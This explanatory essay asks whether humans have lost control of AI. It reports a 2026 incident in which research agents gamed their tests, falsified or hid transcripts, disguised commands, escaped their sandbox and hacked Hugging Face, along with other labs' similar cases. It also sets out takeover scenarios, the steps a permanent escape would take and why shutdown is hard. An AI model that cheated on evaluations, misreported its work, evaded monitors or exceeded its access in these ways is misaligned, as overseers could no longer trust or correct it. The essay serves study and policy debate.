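The record is incomplete because OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, and left out the events of 19 July. It could also remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they used AI agents to read most of it. They describe those agents as often unreliable, so the counts of agents and messages are estimates. The main facts are better supported, because they come from a company with an interest in playing them down and agree with what Hugging Face found independently.

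### Whether the agents knew what they were doing

Some people found the agents' motives reassuring. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) reported that Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, considers such models amoral and believes they did not know they were cheating.

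Both men spoke before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, which support only part of what they said. The agents did have a narrow aim, and nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone. But many wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They also extensively researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, an agent had disguised some of its commands as different ones, though always on a small scale. People need to see what a system is doing to stay in control of it, so this is a problem whether or not the agents meant harm.

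OpenAI says in its defence that the safeguards were off, that the research model was a prototype it never meant to release, and that the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. It says an ordinary customer could not have caused the same incident. But companies have to test their most capable models without safeguards to learn what those models can do, so these conditions will recur with every new generation. OpenAI had also seen warning signs for two months and kept going.

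### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July that its models had also left their test environments and hacked into other systems. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code, without any instruction to do so. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists another incident, which OpenAI confirmed, in which agents used a German wiki as a message board.

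These cases make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a freak event at one careless company. They are weaker evidence that control has been lost for good, because in each case somebody identified the system responsible. A list of known cases can't show whether other escapes have gone unnoticed, but an unnoticed escape is only a possibility until someone finds evidence of one. OpenAI's slow response mainly shows that a large incident can go unnoticed for days.

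Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Las Vegas that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. That is true of breaking in, but to stay out of human control permanently, an AI system has to survive every attempt to remove it. Defenders need to succeed only once if the system runs in one place, but if it has made a thousand copies of itself, they have to find all of them.

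### Christiano's argument that takeover could follow

Paul Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack could be an early form of something permanent. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, speaking only for himself.

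He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do today. In that situation, Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The July incident fell far short of this, because OpenAI's staff stopped the tests within hours of understanding what was happening.

His argument rests on where events are heading. Companies train models by rewarding high scores, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one. Punishing the cheating can teach a model to stop, or to hide it better. In July agents cheated, tried to conceal it, cooperated, broke out to learn how the scorer worked, and ended up in control of the machines that ran their tests. Rob Wiblin of the organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in the summary he published with the lectures that an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course.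 Two further escalations were missing, since the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

The sequence is less continuous than it sounds. OpenAI says the activity on its own cluster played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and some of that activity involved a different model in a separate test. No single group of agents followed a plan from beginning to end. However, later agents could continue from where earlier ones had stopped just by finding their files, so a dangerous sequence of events may not need a plan.

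The two missing steps matter a great deal. The agents were trying to fool what they took to be another AI model reading their transcripts, so people were hardly involved. Their aim was also limited to getting a passing score. Christiano thinks more capable systems might go further, because people can revise a score afterwards, and a system that gave enough weight to its score would have a reason to stop them. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his description of how this might escalate, with the system taking over a company, spreading across the internet, absorbing other companies, recruiting human allies and eventually displacing humanity.

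The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but suspects that many people will not believe this step. He lists several ways the story could end better. The AI might get its score and stop seeking further control, or decide that the risk was too great. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it. The events of July don't rule out any of these, and they roughly match the last one.

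Christiano described much of this in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, before any such incident had occurred. He set out a range of ways an AI could get an undeserved reward, from flattering the person who gives the reward, through falsifying logs and compromising servers, to disempowering humanity so that nobody can ever take the reward back. The agents of July 2026 reached the middle of that range. He expected that if the danger was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. He also considered what would happen if every modern AI system then in existence turned against people at once, and answered that "we'd probably be OK".

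### His probabilities

Christiano says there is a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He has no quantitative model and calls any number a subjective opinion. He thinks the chance of takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He does not expect them to go that fast, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high. El Diario de Sonora's report repeats the coin-flip estimate but leaves out the condition, which makes his view sound more fatalistic than it is.

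He has given lower figures for shorter periods. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so these figures imply that he expected the risk to rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down.

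He changed his mind mainly because of the speed of progress. He mentioned a surge of mathematical results by AI systems in October and evidence from Anthropic and METR that AI was accelerating AI research. These developments would make any future incident harder to contain, but they are not evidence that the missing escalations have begun.

Even the highest of these numbers fits poorly with the belief that control has already been permanently lost. In September Christiano gave an 85% chance that no catastrophic loss of control would happen in the next three years, a forecast that would make little sense if he thought it had already happened. He spent his third lecture on how to reduce the risk through transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes him as calling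 the harms so far "very small-scale", though similar behaviour by much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

### What a permanent escape would require

An agent can get out of its sandbox without taking its model with it. In July the agents reached the internet, but the models that produced their every step were running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could cut the connection. To stay out for good, an AI system would need four things.

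The system would need a copy of its own weights, or trained parameters. For a frontier model these fill a very large file, which developers have strong commercial reasons to guard. The system would also need the expensive specialised chips that frontier models run on, and either money to rent them or a way to use them without the owner noticing. Finally, it would have to survive attempts to remove it, probably by keeping copies with several companies in several countries.

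OpenAI's account of the attack shows agents getting part of the way to operating independently of its systems. They used other people's accounts to store files, ran commands on another company's machines and left behind keys that still worked a week later. The account lists credentials, code and datasets among the things they took, but not their own model's weights. The small control program they installed at Hugging Face could carry out commands but not generate new ones, so it was useless without agents at OpenAI to direct it.

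The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models have the skills for every step of self-replication. In its RepliBench tests, models try to obtain resources, copy model weights, install themselves on new machines and keep running there. In 2025 the best models could rent servers and copy weakly protected weights, but they struggled to pass companies' identity checks for new customers and to set up lasting copies. Across the institute's self-replication evaluations, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

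That is a steep rise, but the institute cautions that these were controlled environments and that real conditions are harder. A test task has a known solution, and nobody is trying to catch the model. The success rate is also for separate tasks, while a real escape would need every step to work in order. If each of four steps had a 60% chance of working, only about 13% of attempts would succeed. But an AI system might make many attempts, and twenty independent ones at those odds would give a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because a defence that stops one copy will often stop the others, and the first failure may alert people. Still, one incident has already involved 700 agents, so nobody should assume that an escaping system would try only once.

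### Why shutting it down could be hard

Christiano used part of his second lecture to explain why switching off an AI system that went wrong, as people often suggest its owners could do, might fail. An AI system that was trying to win could be better than people at hacking, politics and persuasion, and could use drones, robots or new weapons. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also expects it to be hard to get enough people to agree to a shutdown, especially if AI systems interfere with their efforts to coordinate. Anyone who switched off their AI would be at a disadvantage against people, companies and countries that kept theirs.

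He also worries that a company might not be able to afford to undo a takeover of its systems, or might not survive the attempt. OpenAI lost little in July, only some tests, a research cluster it had to rebuild, and a model it had not planned to sell. A company whose main product and daily operations depended on the compromised systems would face a much harder choice, and might delay.

If a system had already spread around the world, governments would need more drastic measures. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025).

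| Option | Cost | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Damage to power grids and everything that depends on them, and a risk of nuclear war | Uncertain, because it would take many explosions and protected equipment could survive |
| Shutting down the global internet | Severe disruption to trade, communication and essential services | Doubtful, because the internet has no central switch and its design helps it route around damage |
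| Releasing specialised software to hunt the rogue AI or occupy the computers it needs | Less direct damage, but the software might itself get out of control | Unknown, because nobody has built and tested such a system |

Vermeer found no reliable solution among them. The first two would hurt people far more than most incidents they might be used to end. Even a complete internet shutdown would only stop copies of the AI from spreading or communicating, and would leave them intact on the machines where they were running. This is good evidence that governments are unprepared for an AI that has already spread. It is also a reason to act earlier, when one company can still end the problem by turning off its own machines.

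A government might reasonably decide to tolerate a rogue AI rather than use nuclear weapons against it. The system would then stay out of control, even though the loss of control was not strictly irreversible.

### The view that this is an ordinary security problem

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the danger from an AI system depends more on the power people give it than on how intelligent it is. Organisations can limit that power with methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with major decisions.

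Much of the July incident fits this view. OpenAI let thousands of agents share one store and one set of credentials, did not stop a test after an alarm, and restarted before it understood the problem. Any security engineer would recognise these mistakes. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who the attacker was or what it wanted. OpenAI has since tightened network access and monitoring, and has used its own models to look for weaknesses, so more capable AI also helps defenders.

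The incident also exposes a weakness in the argument. The agents took access to Hugging Face's servers and to administrator accounts at OpenAI without anyone deciding that they had earned it, in some cases through previously unknown flaws. Limiting the power people give AI is therefore not enough if the AI can obtain more by itself. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last that people will get.

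Whether it is the last depends on how quickly defences improve compared with the agents they have to contain, and a few months of incidents are not enough to tell. The incidents do show that companies can lose control of their own agents for days without knowing it. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers for about two days, and OpenAI lost control of part of its research network, on and off, for several weeks. Both companies regained control, the losses were local, and the damage was modest.

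The strongest evidence that control has been permanently lost would be a working copy of a frontier model on machines that its developer could not find or switch off, and none of these incidents produced one. Copies of open-weight models can be on such machines without any escape, because the developers have published the weights.

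## The argument that released models cannot be recalled

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot take them back. Many such releases have already happened, and anyone who believes control is gone for good can point to them as permanent.

### What a developer gives away

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain everything it has learned. They are stored in ordinary files, so people who have them can run the model without asking the developer, who may never find out. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. In his comparison, the company that owns a closed model controls how customers deal with the helper, but people can take an open-weight helper home and do whatever they want with it.

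A developer that regrets releasing a model can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same. But it doesn't know everyone who has downloaded the files, and one surviving copy is enough to make any number of new ones. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

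Publishing the weights also removes most of the developer's safeguards. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. It can do none of this when somebody runs the model elsewhere. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, with little expertise or money. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face with every safeguard deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had delayed in July 2025 for extra safety tests.

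Researchers are trying to make safeguards that still work after a model is published, for example by erasing dangerous knowledge from it before release. Critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Özcan and colleagues think it is much too early to give up on such safeguards, but nobody has a reliable one yet.

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see what people do with their copies.

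### How far open models are behind

Permanence matters more when the published models are strong. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright.

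Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index omits these because outsiders can't test them.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to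 ten months.

Barry gives a newer figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it also isn't evidence that the gap is about to close. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

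A gap of a few months gives defenders only that long to prepare before people can use a new ability without safeguards, which is a short time to repair the world's software. Averages can also hide large differences between fields. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, surprised American developers in July by coming close to their best models at a fraction of the cost. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tests.

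### Distillation

Developers can narrow the gap by distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and tasks, collect the answers, and train their own weaker model to produce similar ones. They need only the kind of access that customers have, so they can copy part of what the stronger model can do even if its owner keeps the weights secret.

American officials have considered sanctions against Chinese developers they accuse of stealing research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants action against industrial-scale distillation. His critics reply that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports.

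The copy is usually incomplete, because the weaker model can learn only from the answers its developer collects. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. This is plausible, since American companies block many hacking requests and a rival would get few good answers to train on. If so, a closed model's safeguards also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities, though they cannot stop another developer from developing them independently.

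### Cheaper training

A company that never published anything still could not keep a capability to itself forever, because training gets cheaper as algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. It improves when researchers find better training methods, model designs and data. If the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, matching a model that takes C operations to train today will take C / r^t operations after t years.

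GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The table shows what an equally capable model would need if r were 3 or 6.

| Years later | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 7 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 |

At the slower rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 27 over three years, to slightly less than Meta used to train Llama 2-70B in 2023. At the faster rate, it falls by a factor of 216. Many more organisations can afford either amount of computing than could have afforded to train GPT-4.

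Both rates are illustrations, and the true one is very uncertain. Epoch's data allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4, although its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 6.4 times fewer. Over the 21 months between the two models, that is a reduction of about 2.8 times a year, and the rate for equal capability would be somewhat higher because DeepSeek-V3 scored better. But other pairs of models can give implausible results. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 from the previous July, on roughly 86 times less computing power. That gap is too large to be seven months of progress in training efficiency. Some developers use far more computing power than others for the same result, and Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 as speculative.

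Comparisons like these also leave out the computing power used to build any stronger model whose outputs went into the training. A rate measured on one set of tests may not hold for other abilities or for later years. The direction of the trend is much more certain than its speed. As long as other people have chips and continue to do research, withholding a model's weights delays the spread of its abilities but does not prevent it.

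### Whether permanent means out of control

Published weights do not become more capable on their own. Their existing capability stays available, and people can raise it a little by giving the model better tools or training it further. Any larger increase depends on what developers build and publish next. The models of 2026 cannot be recalled, but this does not show that anybody has lost control of later models.

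People also need hardware to use a model. Running millions of copies around the clock takes data centres with specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make those chips, and the chips wear out. Even if a government could not delete any copies, it could still limit how many run at once. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

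This reply works well against fears of an enormous population of uncontrolled AI agents, but less well against fears of a single attack. AISI estimates that each run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand runs with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $46,000, which a criminal gang could afford. Chips are also becoming less of an obstacle to running a model of any given ability. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

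The harm a permanently available model can do also depends on how other people protect themselves. If defenders use newer models to find and repair flaws, an old model becomes less dangerous each year even though nobody can delete it. But they have to get those repairs to users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 was given Firefox repairs that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by sending out repairs faster, but nobody can update the human body that way.

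### Harris's case for a legal limit

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, thinks governments should outlaw the open release of models whose dangerous biological capabilities exceed a certain threshold. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued on the Big Technology Podcast that safeguards on closed models do nothing about open ones, whose protections anyone can strip for about a hundred dollars. He called biology "offense dominant" because someone can invent a disease before a vaccine for it exists.

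Amodei similarly thinks that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. If that is right, a few months' warning from closed models would be far too short. One successful attacker would also be enough to do the harm, so limits on running models at scale would hardly help.

Harris weakens his case by claiming that Chinese open models are now "just as competitive" as American closed ones. The measured gaps contradict this, but his argument doesn't rely on it. The danger depends on whether a model crosses the threshold, and a model six months behind the frontier still crosses it after that delay.

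The law would be harder to write than the principle. Somebody would have to set the threshold and test each model before its release, since testing it afterwards would be too late. A model supplies only knowledge and advice, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the threshold should depend on how much the model helps a real person with the whole task. The law would also have to bind developers everywhere. Harris is betting that Beijing would agree, on the grounds that the Chinese Communist Party cares most about "control and stability".

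He describes the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of "uncontrollability" and calls the current path unsustainable. But he wants people to draw a red line now rather than "go into bunker mode".

### The case for open release

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Shortly before, Hugging Face had to use open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it.

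Open models also have less obvious benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to a technology company. Independent researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Because the developer can't change a released copy or switch it off, users can rely on it and have some control over it, where they would otherwise depend on a handful of companies.

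Both sides have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many of the letter's supporters want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accuse it of exaggerating the danger to protect itself from cheaper rivals. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't make either argument wrong.

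The disagreement is also narrower than the accusations suggest. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed. The remaining dispute is mostly about what should happen to a model that fails.

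Developers often judge whether a model is safe to release by comparing it with existing models, but this standard has a serious flaw. OpenAI released gpt-oss after training a version to perform malicious tasks and concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for this comparison changes with each release. If every release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, developers could reach a very dangerous model through steps that each looked acceptable, and because no release can be undone, the baseline never falls. A fixed limit on particular dangerous abilities would avoid this.

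### Developers that have begun to hold back

Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, have become more cautious. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without publishing its weights. China's government had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

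DeepSeek followed on 3 December with a policy on which models it will publish. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that even the most powerful models would be open. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* reports that under the new policy, DeepSeek will keep a model's weights private unless it can document a margin of safety. The company will look at hacking, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will test models with the safeguards of its online service switched off, which is closer to how they would behave when other people run them.

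The policy shows that developers can still choose whether to release their next model. But DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy, and the policy cannot affect copies people already have. Voluntary restraint also works only if every capable developer practises it. If ten companies could each build a certain dangerous model, and each had an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 65%.

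## The argument that development cannot be stopped in time

Some people accept that no existing AI system is beyond human control but believe that nobody can now stop development before someone builds one that is. On this view, humans have in effect already lost control.

### Russell's two thresholds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes two thresholds. The later one, which he calls the loss-of-control transition, is the point after which AI systems can achieve their objectives whatever people want, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". The earlier one is the point at which too little time remains before that transition for people to work out how to keep such systems under control. Russell thinks the earlier threshold is much harder to notice, and he says that most of the people he talks to believe it has already passed.

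These remarks come from a podcast that the magazine Noema reported on in July 2026. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels writes as if Russell thought the later threshold had passed, but in the remarks he quotes, Russell says only that the earlier one has. Russell's evidence for this is what unnamed people have told him, including people at AI companies who admit that they don't know how to solve the control problem and are hardly working on it.

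The earlier threshold can take the form of an inequality. Let L be the number of years until the loss-of-control transition, and S the number of years until people solve the control problem, both at the current pace. People have crossed the threshold if

L < S

Suppose L is 4 years and S is 6, so the transition would come two years too early. If developers halve the pace at which AI becomes more capable, and safety research continues as before, L becomes 8 and S stays at 6, so the transition would no longer come too early. Doubling the pace of safety research instead would also work, because it would cut S to 3.

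The point of no return therefore comes when no slowdown that people could achieve would be enough, not when this threshold is crossed. If everybody in the example carries on at full speed for t years, L falls to 4 − t and S to 6 − t. They then have to slow development by a factor of at least (6 − t) / (4 − t).

| Years at full speed | L | S | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 times |
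| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 times |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 21 times |

If companies and governments could slow progress by at most a factor of three, the point of no return would come after three years. If they could not slow it by even a factor of 1.5, that point has already passed. Whether it is too late therefore depends on how much they could slow progress, which is a question about politics and business. A complete halt would work at any time before control is lost, but nobody knows when that is.

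The example also assumes that safety research can continue without stronger models. If halving the pace of development also halved that of safety work, L would be 8 and S would be 12, and the slowdown would achieve nothing. Amodei thinks researchers still have plenty to learn from current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

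Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less sure that experiments on today's models will be enough. He expects AI systems to change in important ways that no experiment on a weaker model can show, once they become better than the people supervising them. He still wants to slow development now, partly to give time for mathematical work on safety, which does not have to wait for stronger models.

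### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Russell thinks the heads of AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
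| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Russell describes how this looks to a CEO. If he refused to release another system before solving the control problem, the investors would fire him, the company would go out of business, and nothing would be gained.

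The table applies only if the players think the race is worth winning. CEOs who were certain that the race would kill everyone would gain nothing by coming first. According to Russell, the actual CEOs put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50%, so each can still think the danger is smaller if their own company leads.

He also reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. This changes the game if the companies can check on each other, because each can then offer to slow down for as long as the other does. Suppose that A keeps to such an agreement while B secretly races, and that A finds out after a fraction d of the period and starts racing too. B gets 4 until then and 1 afterwards, an average of 1 + 3d. A gets 0 and then 1, an average of 1 − d. If d is one tenth, the table becomes:

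| | B slows while A does | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows while B does | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| A races | 1.3, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Cheating now brings 1.3 instead of 3, so a company does best to slow down if it expects the other to slow down, but it still does best to race if it expects the other to race. Both could therefore go on racing, even though both would prefer the agreement, because neither expects the other to keep it.

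Fast checking makes that much less likely. With these payoffs, A does better by offering to slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that B will do the same. If cheating went unnoticed for half the period, A would need to think the chance was above 50%. The real race has more than two players, though, and some could train models in secret.

### Fewer than ten people

Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that agreement among "less than 10 people in the world" could probably slow AI development. He meant the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He complained that the CEOs don't want to hear this and "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

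Irving would like governments to act at several levels. Any government can improve its own defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. When developers are about to train a very dangerous model, governments could pause the work for at least a few months. A pause would also let developers use safer methods that run two to ten times slower, which is too slow for any company in a race. The most ambitious step would be a treaty between several countries. He does not expect a pause to ruin the economy, because businesses have barely begun to use existing models and could keep finding uses for them for ten years.

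His short list is good evidence that slowing down is physically and organisationally possible, but the people on it are less free to slow down than it suggests. A board can replace a CEO who slows down alone, and the two most powerful governments have so far refused to help. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

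Governments may still change course, but one CEO told Russell that he does not expect them to act until there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The CEO considers this the best case, because without such a warning the first disaster might be much bigger and perhaps irreversible.

### Pauses and cancelled releases in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. It had no way to check users' nationality, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*

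The government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reported that the model became available again on 1 July.

A single order took a leading model away from users worldwide for almost three weeks, so the American government can stop a product. But the order restricted who could use finished models, and a ban of that kind does not delay the training of new models.

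After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI itself imposed a two-week pause on part of the training of models meant for release. It said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Anthropic announced in August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

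OpenAI had to stop again on 20 September, after a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. This time it paused the training of all its most capable models, and during the pause it had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It has since kept its frontier models off the internet during training and intends to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

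In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Anthropic and Google also released new models that month, according to the blogger Zvi.

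The pauses show that a company can stop for safety reasons in the middle of a race and survive. But OpenAI's two training pauses add up to only about 25 days, and the first covered just part of its training, while people in the example above needed two extra years. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and its rivals did not have to stop while it made repairs. A company can finish security repairs like these in weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to solve the control problem.

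### Attempts to agree on a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he thought that a more capable system that behaved as the agents did in July could do far more damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with employee-level access, to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

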